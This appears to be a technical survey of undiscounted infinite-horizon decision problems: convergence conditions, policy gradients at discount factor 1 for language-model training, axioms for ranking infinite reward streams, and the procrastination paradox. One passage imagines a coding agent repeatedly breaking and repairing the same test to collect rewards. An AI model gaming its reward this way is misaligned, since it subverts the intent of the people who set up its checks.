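- A discounted problem first needs rewriting as an undiscounted one. At each step, the process moves with probability 1 − γ to an extra state, sometimes called the grave, where it stays for ever and earns nothing. If no reward exceeds M, the expected positive rewards add up to at most M/(1 − γ).

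According to Feinberg, it was unclear for a long time how even to state results that covered all three, and textbooks treated them separately.

Yu (2014), in *On Convergence of Value Iteration*, describes what the condition restores, using costs instead of rewards. The expected running totals converge to the expected final total, so the two comparisons that disagree about the doubling bet agree under the condition. The optimal value solves the optimality equation, and for any chosen margin, some policy comes within that margin of the optimal value. If there are countably many states, each with finitely many actions, then stationary policies can come as close as one likes to the optimal value for any given starting state. Feinberg credits this last result to Jan van der Wal.

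Hordijk's stronger condition, for what he called convergent dynamic programming, requires the expected sum of the rewards' absolute values to be finite under every policy, so every policy has a finite expected total. A stationary optimal policy then exists if there are finitely many states and actions. In larger problems, an optimal policy exists exactly when conserving policies, which never give up any optimal value, can earn totals arbitrarily close to that value. The growing prize has no optimal policy because its only conserving policy earns nothing.

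| Problem | General Convergence Condition | Finite absolute totals |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rewards with discounting | holds | holds |
| Growing prize | holds | holds |
| Pay 1 to leave, or 0.001 per step to stay | holds | fails |
| Blackmailer with an infinite optimal value | fails | fails |
| Doubling bet | fails | fails |

Neither condition makes value iteration from zero reliable. Yu notes that it can fail even with finitely many states and actions. Suppose an agent can wait for a reward of 0, or borrow 1 now and repay 2 at the next step, after which the process ends. Borrowing loses 1 overall, so the optimal value is 0, achieved by always waiting. But if only the first T steps count, the agent can borrow at the last one, and the repayment is not counted. The best total is therefore 1 for every finite horizon, and value iteration stays at 1. This incorrect value also solves the optimality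 equation, since waiting appears to be worth 1 and borrowing is worth 1 − 2 = −1.

Yu proves that replacing any positive estimate with zero after each round makes value iteration converge to the optimal value in finite problems where every optimal value is finite and at most zero. In the loan problem, this gives the correct value of 0 from the first round.

The General Convergence Condition also excludes some harmless problems. Suppose a traveller can drive round a loop that gives a reward of 1 and then a reward of −2. If the traveller never leaves the loop, the positive rewards alone sum to infinity, so the condition fails. Yet each lap loses 1, so nobody would want to stay in the loop. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) handles such cases with different conditions. Without randomness, the requirements are that every loop has a negative total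 reward and that the destination is reachable from everywhere, and the paper extends these to random transitions.

### Discount factor 1 in language-model training

In reinforcement learning for language models, the state is usually the text so far, and each action adds a token. Often the only reward comes at the end of the response. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a discount factor of 1 as standard.

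Discounting can make a model finish a task in fewer turns, just as it shortens written answers. *GEM* (2025) trained a small language model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, with feedback after each guess on whether the number was higher or lower. Lower discount factors led to fewer guesses, close to the about 5.6 needed when repeatedly halving the range.

Speed is less useful when a task needs many steps. *ProCredit* (2026) calls the effect of discounting a length tax. An extra turn that leaves the state unchanged multiplies the value of all later rewards by γ, so with γ = 0.95 a reward on turn 30 has less than a quarter of its full weight at the start. In *ProCredit*'s experiments, discounting made agents take fewer turns on tasks of every difficulty but also lowered their accuracy, mainly on the medium and hard ones. Ayoub and colleagues found the same trade-off when they lowered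 the discount factor too far.

A training algorithm can use a discount factor even when its objective is undiscounted. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) defines the objective as the undiscounted total reward, which it assumes is finite for every policy. The discount factor only changes how the algorithm estimates each action's effect, adding some bias to reduce noise.

### A value that jumps

Policy gradient methods, which are widely used in this kind of training, repeatedly adjust a policy's probabilities to raise its expected total reward. Most proofs that they work assume a discount factor below 1. Lee and Ryu extend the theory to a discount factor of 1 for processes with finitely many states and actions. They assume that the expected sums of positive and of negative rewards are both finite under every policy, which amounts to Hordijk's condition. This condition holds when a response gets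 a single bounded reward at the end.

The assumption doesn't remove every difficulty. One of the examples contains the stay-or-pay problem, with a reward of −1 for leaving. Staying for ever is worth 0. But an agent that leaves with probability ε > 0 at each step will eventually leave, so its expected total is −1, however small ε is. The value therefore jumps at ε = 0. Discounting removes this jump. At γ = 0.99, a policy with ε = 0.0001 is worth about −0.01.

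A second state in the same example has the opposite reward, so it repeats the take-or-wait problem. Staying and leaving both have an optimal action value of 1, meaning that each is worth 1 if the agent acts optimally afterwards. An agent that learns these values perfectly may therefore still stay for ever.

### Counting visits to transient states

Lee and Ryu deal with the jump by classifying states as recurrent or transient. Under a given policy, a state is recurrent if an agent that starts there is certain to return, and transient otherwise. An agent that starts in a recurrent state visits it infinitely often, so under their assumption the expected reward there must be zero. The total expected reward therefore comes entirely from transient states, which the agent visits only finitely many times on average.

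The jump happens when a state changes between recurrent and transient. The state where the agent can stay is recurrent if the agent never leaves and transient if it leaves with any positive probability. Policies that give every action a positive probability all allow the same transitions, so they have the same recurrent and transient states, and the value changes continuously among them. Language models are normally such policies because they sample tokens using a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero.

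The usual discounted theory weights each state by the share of discounted time that the agent spends there. At a discount factor of 1, this is undefined. Lee and Ryu replace it with the transient visitation measure, which is the expected number of visits to each transient state. Recurrent states count as zero. A policy's expected total is then

Σ (expected visits to s) × (expected reward per visit to s),

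where the sum runs over the transient states. In the example, an agent that leaves with probability 0.01 makes 100 visits on average, with an expected reward of −0.01 each, for a total of −1. With a probability of 0.0001, it makes 10,000 visits at −0.0001 each, and the total is again −1.

The same visit counts give the policy gradient. To first order, a small change in the policy changes the expected total reward by a sum over transient states and actions. Each term is the expected number of visits to the state, times the change in the action's probability there, times the action's value under the current policy.

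Restricting the policies to those that give both actions some chance removes the discontinuity, but it also excludes the best policy, which always stays and is worth 0 in the bad state. Every remaining policy is worth −1 there. Training doesn't move towards the best policy either. Leaving is worth −1, and staying is also worth −1 because the agent will leave later, so the gradient doesn't favour staying. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of leaving, staying would be worth about −0.50, and training would favour it.

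When rewards are non-negative, this loss disappears. Lee and Ryu prove that the value is then continuous at every optimal policy, so policies that give every action positive probability can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. In the good state, for example, a policy that leaves with any positive probability earns the full 1.

### When the training methods converge

Lee and Ryu prove convergence for two methods. Projected policy gradient takes a step along the gradient and then moves to the nearest policy that gives every action at least a fixed probability α. Natural policy gradient multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

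| Method | What its value approaches | Gap after k rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Projected, minimum probability α | the best value with that minimum | at most proportional to 1/k |
| Natural, constant step size | the least upper bound for policies that give every action some chance | at most proportional to 1/k |
| Natural, step sizes that grow fast enough | the same least upper bound | shrinks by at least a constant factor per round |

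The results require every state to have some chance of being the starting state. With non-negative rewards, natural policy gradient reaches the true optimal value, and projected policy gradient can get arbitrarily close to it if α is small enough. Guaranteeing that the step sizes grow fast enough requires knowing how much the distribution of starting states differs from the distribution of states that a good policy visits, which is usually unknown.

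The theorems also assume a separate set of probabilities for each state, but a language model uses one neural network for all states. When the method estimates action values from simulated runs, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁵ with a constant step size and 1/ε² with increasing step sizes.

Lee and Ryu tested both methods on two small grid worlds where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Natural policy gradient reached the optimal value. Projected policy gradient levelled off below it, but came closer as α fell from 0.1 to 0.01. In the example with the jump, both methods stayed below the optimum, as the theory predicts.

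### What finite responses remove

A maximum response length removes most of these problems. If each reward is bounded, so is the total, and infinity minus infinity can't arise. The agent also can't put off a reward forever, because it must take it by the last step. The jump disappears too, because with at most N steps, leaving with probability ε per step is worth −(1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ), which changes continuously with ε. But this value falls more steeply near ε = 0 as N grows. With ε = 0.0001, it is about −0.095 for 1,000 steps and almost exactly −1 for 100,000.

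This also limits how much Lee and Ryu's theorems add for ordinary language-model training. If the state is the whole text so far, it never repeats. If the text has a maximum length, the problem has a finite horizon, and a discount factor of 1 was never an obstacle for such problems. If it has no maximum length, there are infinitely many states, and the theorems don't apply. The theorems are most useful when there are finitely many states and the agent can return to them any number of times, as with a model that sees only its most recent text.

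A task with no fixed end can bring back the original problems, especially if rewards arrive along the way. Suppose a coding agent gets 1 whenever it repairs a failing test and −1 whenever it breaks a working one. It could break and repair the same test forever, making its total gains and total losses both infinite, even though each reward is small and there are only two states. Removing the penalty would be worse, because the same cycle would then have an infinite total and count as optimal. A single reward on completion keeps the total finite, but the agent can still postpone completion forever. If one mistake is irreversible, a softmax policy with the same small chance of making it at every step will eventually make it.

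### Is the undiscounted total more expressive?

Baldan, Gurke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* that the undiscounted total is "more general and strictly more expressive" than the discounted one. Any discounted problem becomes an undiscounted one if we add a grave state, which ends the process and can be entered at every step. The reverse doesn't hold, because a discounted problem can't describe a state in which stopping is impossible. Discounting can also misrepresent the goal, as when someone wants to know the probability of ever reaching a target, however long it takes.

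The extra generality makes learning harder. An agent that learns a problem's probabilities by trial and error may overestimate a reward early on. In an undiscounted problem with a loop, later rounds of value iteration may never correct the error, just as a guess of 5 in the take-or-wait problem stays at 5. Baldan and colleagues solve this for non-negative rewards by shrinking the estimates slightly in each round. The amount of shrinkage fades to zero, but slowly enough that the total is unlimited. For example, multiplying by 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on takes the guess of 5 to 2.5, 1.67, 1.25 and 1, after which it dips to 0.83 and then climbs back towards the correct value of 1. Baldan and colleagues prove that the method converges to the optimal value from any starting guess, even while the agent is still estimating the probabilities, provided the optimal value is finite.

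That proviso weakens the claim of greater generality. Baldan and colleagues show that, in a finite process with non-negative rewards, every optimal value is finite exactly when there is no reward inside any set of states where the agent can remain for ever. Their theory therefore excludes an agent that earns 1 at every step for ever, although discounting gives that agent a finite value.

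## Axioms for patient rankings and the limits of a complete one

The substitutes for the plain sum often rank the same streams differently. One way to choose among them is to list the properties that any patient ranking of streams should have, which economists call axioms, and work out which rankings have them.

The two central axioms are Pareto and anonymity. Under Pareto, a stream with more reward at some date and no less at any other is better. Under anonymity, swapping the rewards at two dates makes no difference, so a reward counts the same at date 1,000 as at date 1. Repeated swaps extend this to any rearrangement of finitely many dates. Discounting violates anonymity, and average reward violates Pareto because a finite total gain leaves the long-run average unchanged. The catching-up rule satisfies both axioms but leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

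### Why anonymity can't cover every rearrangement

It might seem that a fully patient agent should be indifferent to infinite rearrangements too. But Pareto rules this out. Take

u = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and v = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …).

The streams differ only at date 1, so v is better by Pareto. But v is also a rearrangement of u, in which the reward at date 2 moves to date 1, those at dates 4, 6, 8, … move to dates 2, 4, 6, …, and those at dates 1, 3, 5, … move to dates 3, 5, 7, …. If every rearrangement left a stream equally good, u and v would tie.

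Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, considers infinite rearrangements that divide time into blocks of equal length and shuffle rewards only within each block. A ranking can satisfy Pareto and be indifferent to all of these, in which case (1, 0, 1, 0, …) ties with (0, 1, 0, 1, …). The catching-up rule ranks the first of those streams higher, so it is less patient than it could be. It is not obvious, however, which further rearrangements to include. According to Lauwers, the largest groups of suitable rearrangements involve free ultrafilters, which nobody can describe explicitly.

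A different axiom, permutation invariance, requires the ranking of two streams to stay the same when both are rearranged in the same way. This doesn't conflict with Pareto, but *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) points out that it excludes both overtaking and catching-up, because their rankings depend on the order in which rewards arrive.

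### Continuity and real-valued scores

The economist Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous ranking satisfies both Pareto and anonymity. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025) states this result for continuity under uniform convergence. A sequence of streams converges uniformly to a stream y if the largest difference from y at any date tends to zero. Continuity requires that if no stream in the sequence is better than a stream x, y is not better than x.

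A short argument shows the conflict. Let x be a stream that pays 0 at date 1 and pays every fraction from 0 to 1 at some later date. Let y be the same stream with the first reward raised to 1. For any n, choose date 1 and one date each at which x pays 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. Move the reward of 1 to date 1, and give each of the other chosen dates the next lower reward on the list. The new stream is a finite rearrangement of x, so it ties with x. It matches y except at n dates, where it is 1/n lower. As n grows, the new streams converge uniformly to y, so continuity implies that y is no better than x, which contradicts Pareto because y pays more at date 1 and the same at every other date.

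A patient agent has good reason to give up this kind of continuity, because it makes a loss of 1/n at each of n dates negligible when n is large, although the losses always add up to 1.

Dropping continuity still doesn't allow a ranking by real-valued scores. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function of streams satisfies both axioms, even if the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. To see why, list the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let u(r) be the stream that pays 1 at date n if qₙ is below r and 0 otherwise. Let v(r) be the same stream with one of its zeros raised to 1. If s is greater than r, then u(s) pays 1 at infinitely many dates when u(r) pays 0, so it beats v(r), if necessary after swapping two dates of v(r). A function W that satisfies both axioms would therefore give

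W(u(r)) < W(v(r)) < W(u(s)) < W(v(s)).

Each r would have its own interval, from W(u(r)) to W(v(r)), and no two intervals would overlap. Every interval contains a rational number, so there would be at least as many rational numbers as real numbers, which is false.

The same streams show that no real-valued function can preserve every overtaking ranking, because v(r) overtakes u(r) and u(s) overtakes v(r). Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) proved this extension of Basu and Mitra's result in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*. Ord avoids the problem by using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes.

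### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

A ranking doesn't have to assign scores to streams, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both axioms exist. His proof starts with the partial ranking that follows directly from the axioms, in which u beats v if some finite rearrangement of u gives at least as much reward as v at every date and more at some date. A general theorem then extends this partial ranking to a complete one. The theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them.

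Lauwers describes another construction, which uses a free ultrafilter to classify every set of dates as large or small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. Finite sets are small, any set that contains a large set is large, and the intersection of two large sets is large. One stream is at least as good as another if the dates on which its running total is at least as high form a large set.

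A ranking based on a free ultrafilter compares every pair of streams, but many of its rankings are arbitrary. In the alternating process with c = 1, the first action leads at odd dates and the second at even dates, so which one ranks higher depends on whether the ultrafilter counts the odd or the even dates as large. Ord notes that the overtaking rule ranks one stream strictly above another exactly when every free ultrafilter does.

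Zame (2007) proved in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that the dependence on the axiom of choice is unavoidable. For the main step, with streams of zeros and ones, suppose a complete ranking satisfies both axioms and a separate fair coin toss determines each entry of u and v. Finite rearrangements don't affect which stream ranks higher, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, the probability that u ranks above v is 0 or 1. By symmetry, v ranks above u with the same probability. Both probabilities can't be 1, so both are 0, and the streams tie with probability 1.

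Flipping the first entry of u gives a stream that is just as random, so it also ties with v with probability 1. Then u almost always ties with its altered version. This contradicts Pareto, because the two streams differ only at date 1, where one has the larger reward. The argument assumed only that the event "u ranks above v" has a probability, so that assumption must be false, which means the event is non-measurable.

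One precise meaning of "cannot be written down" is that the existence of a complete ranking of the required kind can't be proved from the axioms that suffice for most of classical analysis. Those are the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, plus a weaker principle called dependent choice, which allows a sequence of choices made one after another. In 1970, Robert Solovay constructed a mathematical universe where these axioms hold and every set of real numbers is measurable. No such ranking exists in that universe, so the axioms can't imply that one exists.

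With the full axiom of choice, complete rankings that satisfy both Pareto and anonymity exist, but Zame showed that no one can prove from the standard axioms that a particular formula defines one. His proof uses a second model of set theory that Solovay had constructed, in which the axiom of choice holds and every set of real numbers that a formula defines is measurable.

Lauwers reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Any infinite set of dates n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … defines two streams that take turns giving a reward of 1 per step: the first from n₁ until just before n₂, the second from n₂ until just before n₃, and so on. Dropping n₁ from the set swaps the streams' roles, apart from the first stretch. Lauwers showed that dropping suitable dates can always change whether the second stream is better. The sets for which it is better therefore form a non-Ramsey collection, named after a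 theorem by the same Frank Ramsey who rejected discounting. Solovay's first universe contains no such collections. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) shows that neither non-measurable sets nor non-Ramsey collections are enough to guarantee a complete ranking.

Weakening Pareto helps only in some cases. The table shows, for each kind of improvement, whether an explicit complete ranking can count it and also satisfy anonymity.

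| Improvements that must count | Possible rewards | Explicit complete ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| At any one date | 0 and 1 | no |
| At infinitely many dates | 0 and 1 | no |
| At a share of dates that tends to 100% | any finite set | yes |
| At a share of dates that tends to 100% | any infinite set | no |
| At every date | 0 and 1 | yes |
| At every date | all numbers from 0 to 1 | no |
| At every date | all whole numbers, including negative ones | no |

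The two rows on shares of dates come from *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020). With finitely many possible rewards, ranking streams by the lower limit of their average reward works, because every improvement has at least some minimum size and so raises the average. With infinitely many, the improvements can shrink towards zero and leave the average unchanged. When the rewards are 0 and 1 and only improvements at every date must count, it is enough to rank (1, 1, 1, …) first and all other streams equal. *Paretian social welfare relations and Baire property* (2020) lists the negative result for whole numbers. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) studies a demand slightly stronger than the one in the last three rows and again finds cases where every complete ranking is non-constructive.

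In their correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen construct complete anonymous rankings in which a stream ties only with its own finite rearrangements, so two random streams almost never tie. This disproves Zame's further claim that almost all pairs of streams must tie or go unranked under any anonymous ranking, although Zame's other theorems stand. The construction again uses the axiom of choice.

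Explicit rules leave almost all random pairs of streams unranked. If coin tosses determine u and v, the difference between their running totals is a random walk that keeps reaching large positive and large negative values, so neither stream catches up with the other. But an agent rarely has to choose between random streams. In a finite decision process, the expected rewards of a stationary policy settle into a repeating pattern. Average overtaking, which averages the difference between running totals, ranks every pair of such streams.

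### Five axioms and what they imply

Jonsson starts with five axioms that catching-up, average overtaking and 1-optimality all satisfy.

- Pareto.
- Anonymity.
- Consistency: cut both streams off at date n by setting all later rewards to zero. If the cut-off u is better than the cut-off v for every n from some date on, then u is at least as good as v.
- Stationarity: putting the same reward in front of both streams doesn't change their ranking.
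- Translation invariance: adding the same stream to both streams doesn't change their ranking.

Anonymity and translation invariance together imply that moving any amount of reward from one date to another yields an equally good stream. For example, (1, 0, 0, …) ties with (0, 1, 0, …) by anonymity. By translation invariance, adding (2, 1, 0, …) to both preserves the tie, so (3, 1, 0, …) ties with (2, 2, 0, …). If two streams differ at only finitely many dates, Pareto then implies that the one with the larger total over those dates is better.

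Basu and Mitra's utilitarian ranking of 2007 goes only slightly further. Stream u is at least as good as v if, for some date N, its running total up to N and each of its later rewards are at least as large as v's. This ranks (0, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, …), since both running totals are 2 at date 2 and the first stream has larger rewards afterwards. It doesn't rank (3, 0, 3, 0, …) against (1, 1, 1, 1, …), because the first stream has the smaller reward at every even date. The overtaking rule ranks the first stream higher, since its running total is always larger.

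Reaching that verdict requires an axiom that links finite comparisons to infinite ones. Brock's 1970 axioms for the overtaking rule include one, a stricter form of consistency. It says that u is strictly better than another stream if u is better when both are cut off at any sufficiently late date. The cut-off streams differ at only finitely many dates, so the one with the larger total ranks higher. Therefore u is better whenever its running total stays ahead from some date on.

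The extra comparisons don't always change which plans are unbeaten. If one plan beats another under the utilitarian ranking, it eventually stays ahead by a fixed margin. A weakly maximal plan is one that no alternative beats by such a margin, so it is also unbeaten under the utilitarian ranking. Kuntal Banerjee and Mitra showed in 2009 that the converse holds in a class of one-good growth models, so a planner in those models can identify the weakly maximal plans without assuming any form of consistency.

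### Jonsson's theorem

Jonsson proved that, in a decision process with finitely many states and actions, a stationary policy is average overtaking optimal among stationary policies if it is at least as good as every other stationary policy under some ranking that satisfies the five axioms.

In the alternating process, the first action leads to u = (2, 0, 2, 0, …), and the second leads to (c, u), the same stream delayed by one step with c in front. Let c = 1.2 and suppose that u is at least as good as (1.2, u). By stationarity, (1.2, u) is then at least as good as (1.2, 1.2, u), so u is at least as good as (1.2, 1.2, u). But those two streams differ only at the first two dates, where u totals 2 and the other totals 2.4. This contradicts the supposition, so if the ranking has a best policy, that policy must choose the second action, as average overtaking does. For c = 0.8, the same argument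 rules out the second action.

For the general proof, let D be the stream of differences between two policies' running totals, u's minus v's. Since u − v = D − (0, D), translation invariance implies that u is at least as good as v exactly when D is at least as good as (0, D). Suppose that D is at least as good as (0, D) but has a negative average. By stationarity, D is also at least as good as the delayed stream formed by putting k zeros in front of D, for any k. At any late date, the delayed stream's running total minus D's is the negative of the sum of the last k entries of D. If k is large enough, this difference is above some fixed positive number at every late date. Consistency and Pareto then make the delayed stream strictly better than D, which is a contradiction. So the average of D is at least zero, which is the condition for u to rank at least as high as v under average overtaking.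 If the two policies have different average rewards, the difference in their running totals grows without limit, and consistency ranks them directly.

The proof requires the average of any k consecutive entries of D to be close to the overall average when k is large, wherever those entries begin. Stationary policies with equal average rewards guarantee this, because each policy's expected rewards are a repeating pattern plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially. Policies that depend on the date don't guarantee it, because they can produce ever longer blocks of ones and zeros, so the average of k consecutive entries of D may be far from the overall average.

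The impossibility results also apply to a complete ranking of all policies. If an agent in a single state can choose a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, its policies can produce every stream of zeros and ones, and no explicit complete ranking of those streams satisfies Pareto and anonymity. The agent doesn't need such a ranking to find the best policy, though, because always choosing 1 gives the highest possible reward at every step.

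The theorem doesn't guarantee a best policy, because the catching-up rule satisfies all five axioms but has no best policy in the alternating process when c is strictly between 0 and 2. Jonsson guarantees one by adding two axioms: the ranking must be complete for streams from stationary policies, and it must be continuous. The ranking then agrees with average overtaking on all those streams. Unlike Diamond's continuity axiom, this one doesn't conflict with Pareto and anonymity, because Jonsson can measure the distance between streams by adding up their differences over all dates. By that measure, the streams in the argument against Diamond's version never get close, because their n differences of 1/n always add up to 1.

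Alternatively, Pareto, translation invariance and a "compensation principle" are enough. Under this principle, delaying a stream by one step makes no difference if the reward inserted at the start equals the stream's long-run average. By this principle, the two actions in the alternating process tie at c = 1.

### Which axioms are open to doubt?

Translation invariance is controversial if the rewards belong to different people. Together with anonymity, it implies that (3, 1, 0, …) ties with (2, 2, 0, …), which rules out a preference for equality. Lauwers describes complete rankings that satisfy Pareto and anonymity but give priority to the worst-off generations, a priority that is incompatible with translation invariance. The axiom is easier to accept for a single agent whose rewards already measure how much each outcome matters.

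Stationarity rules out the arbitrary orderings that ultrafilter rankings produce. If the odd dates form a large set, such a ranking places the first action higher in the alternating process even when c is 1.9. Putting the same reward in front of both streams shifts the original rewards by one date and reverses the order. It is hard to see why a shared first reward should change which action ranks higher.

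Consistency is the most doubtful of the five axioms, because it assumes that finite comparisons are a guide to infinite ones. Brock's strict version makes the agent slightly impatient. The streams (1, 0, 0, …) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) both total 1, but the first has the larger running total at every date, so under Brock's version it must be strictly better. Jonsson's version only requires it to be at least as good, which allows a tie.

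The proof also needs consistency only when transitions are random. Without randomness, a stationary policy's rewards eventually repeat exactly. If k is a multiple of the period, the delayed stream in the proof then differs from D at only finitely many dates, so the other four axioms are enough, as in the example with c = 1.2. A similar argument covers policies with different average rewards. With random transitions, the shrinking remainder may leave infinitely many small differences, which the proof handles using consistency.

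The remaining objection is that consistency cuts streams off in calendar order. Someone who thinks order shouldn't matter could require permutation invariance instead, but this has a serious drawback. Let c be 1,000 in the alternating process. The second action's rewards minus the first's are then 998, 2, −2, 2, −2, …. Suppose that the second action is at least as good. By translation invariance and permutation invariance, every rearrangement of these differences is at least as good as a stream of zeros, and so is the sum of any two rearrangements. Choose two rearrangements that both have 998 at date 1 and −2 at the next 1,000 dates, but have opposite signs at every later date. Their sum is 1,996 at date 1, −4 at each of the next 1,000 dates and 0 afterwards. This totals −2,004, which is worse than a stream of zeros. Under permutation invariance, an agent that accepts Pareto, anonymity and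 translation invariance therefore can't rank the second action at least as high as the first, even though the second gives 1,000 at the start instead of 2 and both streams then alternate between the same rewards for ever.

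## Specifying an agent of unbounded patience

Average overtaking gives a designer a sound way to rank stationary policies in a finite decision process. But an agent has to carry out its plan one action at a time, often in a world with too many states to list. Discounting helps with this too, for a reason mostly unrelated to keeping sums finite.

### Futures that agree for a long time

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and two futures bring the same rewards for the first N steps. Whatever happens afterwards, their discounted values differ by at most γᴺ/(1 − γ), which is a fraction γᴺ of the largest possible value. Limiting the difference to 1% of that maximum takes 459 steps of agreement when γ = 0.99 and 46,050 when γ = 0.9999. Discounted value is therefore continuous in the sense that futures that agree for long enough have nearly equal value. This differs from Diamond's condition,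 which measures the distance between streams by their largest difference at any date.

Undiscounted criteria lack this continuity. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it presses a button, and no other reward. For any N, a plan to press at step N + 1 is identical to a plan never to press for the first N steps, yet its total reward is 1 rather than 0. Average overtaking also ranks pressing higher, because the cumulative reward stays ahead by 1 from then on.

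Continuity guarantees a best plan if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Some sequence of plans has values that approach the least upper bound. Infinitely many of these plans share the same first action, infinitely many of those also respond in the same way at the second step, and so on. These shared choices make up a limit plan. For any N, some plans arbitrarily late in the sequence agree with the limit plan for N steps, so by continuity its value equals the least upper bound. Without continuity, the last inference fails. The plans that press after 1, 2, 3, … steps are each worth 1, but they converge to never pressing.

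Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove more generally that a best policy exists if the weighted reward still obtainable after date t shrinks to zero as t grows, uniformly over all policies. Bounded rewards whose weights have a finite sum always meet this condition. Without discounting, the condition holds only if the environment's own rewards fade over time. They call the undiscounted approach elegant because any preference for early or late rewards can then be built into the environment. But the designer loses a direct way to adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

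The rewards must be bounded even with discounting. If a prize grows by 2% a step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gains about 1% each time it waits, so it never collects the prize.

A patient agent may also have reason to reject continuity. Continuity implies that a civilisation that flourishes for some finite time and then ends is almost as good as one that flourishes for ever. Anyone who denies this can't rely on continuity to guarantee a best plan.

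### The procrastination paradox

The button is another take-or-wait problem. In a 2013 note, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version he called the procrastination paradox, in which each agent waits because it trusts its successor.

In an endless chain of agents, each agent hands over to the next and wants someone to press the button. Each agent reasons that its successor will either press it or have proved that a later agent will. Because it trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button later and that it doesn't need to. Since every agent reasons this way, nobody presses the button.

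The argument for each agent depends on the next agent, so it never reaches a case that holds on its own. In a chain with a known last agent, that agent has no successor to rely on and must press.

The theorem behind the note is about the formal theories the agents use to prove things. Suppose a computer program can list theories T₁, T₂, T₃, …, each containing ordinary arithmetic, and each Tₙ proves that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Then every theory on the list proves something false. To see why, let agent n press unless Tₙ proves that some later agent presses. Tₙ can prove that either agent n + 1 presses or Tₙ₊₁ proves that a still later agent presses. In the second case a later agent does press, because Tₙ proves that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Tₙ therefore proves that some later agent presses, so agent n waits. This holds for every n, so no agent presses, and every theory has proved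 something false.

The theories need not contradict themselves, because no finite check can reveal the error. One can verify that agents 1 to 1,000 wait, but agent 1,001 might still press. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had constructed a chain of this kind in which every theory is consistent but unsound, meaning it proves something false.

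*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) discusses how much trust is too much. The agents' conclusion has the form "there is some m for which a check succeeds at every k", because agent m presses only if no search ever finds a certain proof. A theory is 2-consistent if every statement of this form that it proves is true. In earlier work, Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Endless sequences exist for 1-consistency, which covers only statements that a finite search can confirm. For sequences that no program can list, the answer depends partly on how the theories describe the sequence.

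Even a weak form of trust is enough for some goals. Fallenstein describes a chain of theories in which theory n is ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, then theory n + 1 is consistent. A computer can check the condition for any particular n, so each theory proves that the next is consistent. If standard set theory is consistent, every theory in the chain is also sound.

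Agents that use these theories can safely hand over a goal such as "never destroy the world" to a successor. If a plan would end the world, it would do so on some definite date, and arithmetic could prove this, so a consistent successor theory can't prove that the plan is safe. Trust in consistency is not enough for a goal such as "press the button eventually", because if nobody ever presses it, there is no date at which the failure becomes provable.

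The paradox also arises when agents use probabilities instead of proofs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probability that a program outputs 1, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose each agent must press if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press, and may otherwise press or wait. Let bₙ be the oracle's probability that agent n or a later one presses. If bₙ were below 1, bₙ₊₁ would be too, since it can't exceed bₙ. Agent n would then have to press, making bₙ equal to 1. So every bₙ is 1, and every agent is free to wait. The oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to an event that never happens, just as value iteration can keep a wrong initial guess forever.

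Some researchers doubt that this problem needs solving. Endless chains of agents seem unlikely, many methods of reasoning break down on infinite problems, and it may be unreasonable to demand correct answers there. The usual reply is that the correct answer here is obvious, since anyone can see that the button stays unpressed unless someone presses it. A formal account of reasoning that fails to reach this answer does not capture how people reason about such cases, which is a reason to trust it less elsewhere.

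The reply is convincing for the button, which has a best plan, but weaker for the growing prize, which has none. With the growing prize, a designer still has to prevent the agent from waiting for ever.

In the button case, if all the agents are in the same situation and follow the same rule, they either all press or all wait, and pressing is better. This simple remedy fails for the growing prize because the situation changes at every step, so an agent can always plan to stop one step later.

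### Hutter's lazy immortals

Marcus Hutter had to address the choice of horizon when defining AIXI, an idealised, uncomputable agent that gives some weight to every computable environment and chooses actions with the highest expected reward. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes the choice of lifespan or horizon as the model's "only significant arbitrariness".

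Letting the lifespan go to infinity doesn't remove this choice safely. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* illustrates its warning that "Immortal agents are lazy" with an agent that gets no reward for resting and 1 per step for working, but must rest before it can work. Resting for s steps allows about s² steps of rewarded work. An agent that knows it will live for 110 steps should rest for 10 and work for 100. With 10,100 steps, it should rest for 100 and work for 10,000. The initial rest grows with the lifespan, and the limit of these plans is to rest forever and earn nothing.

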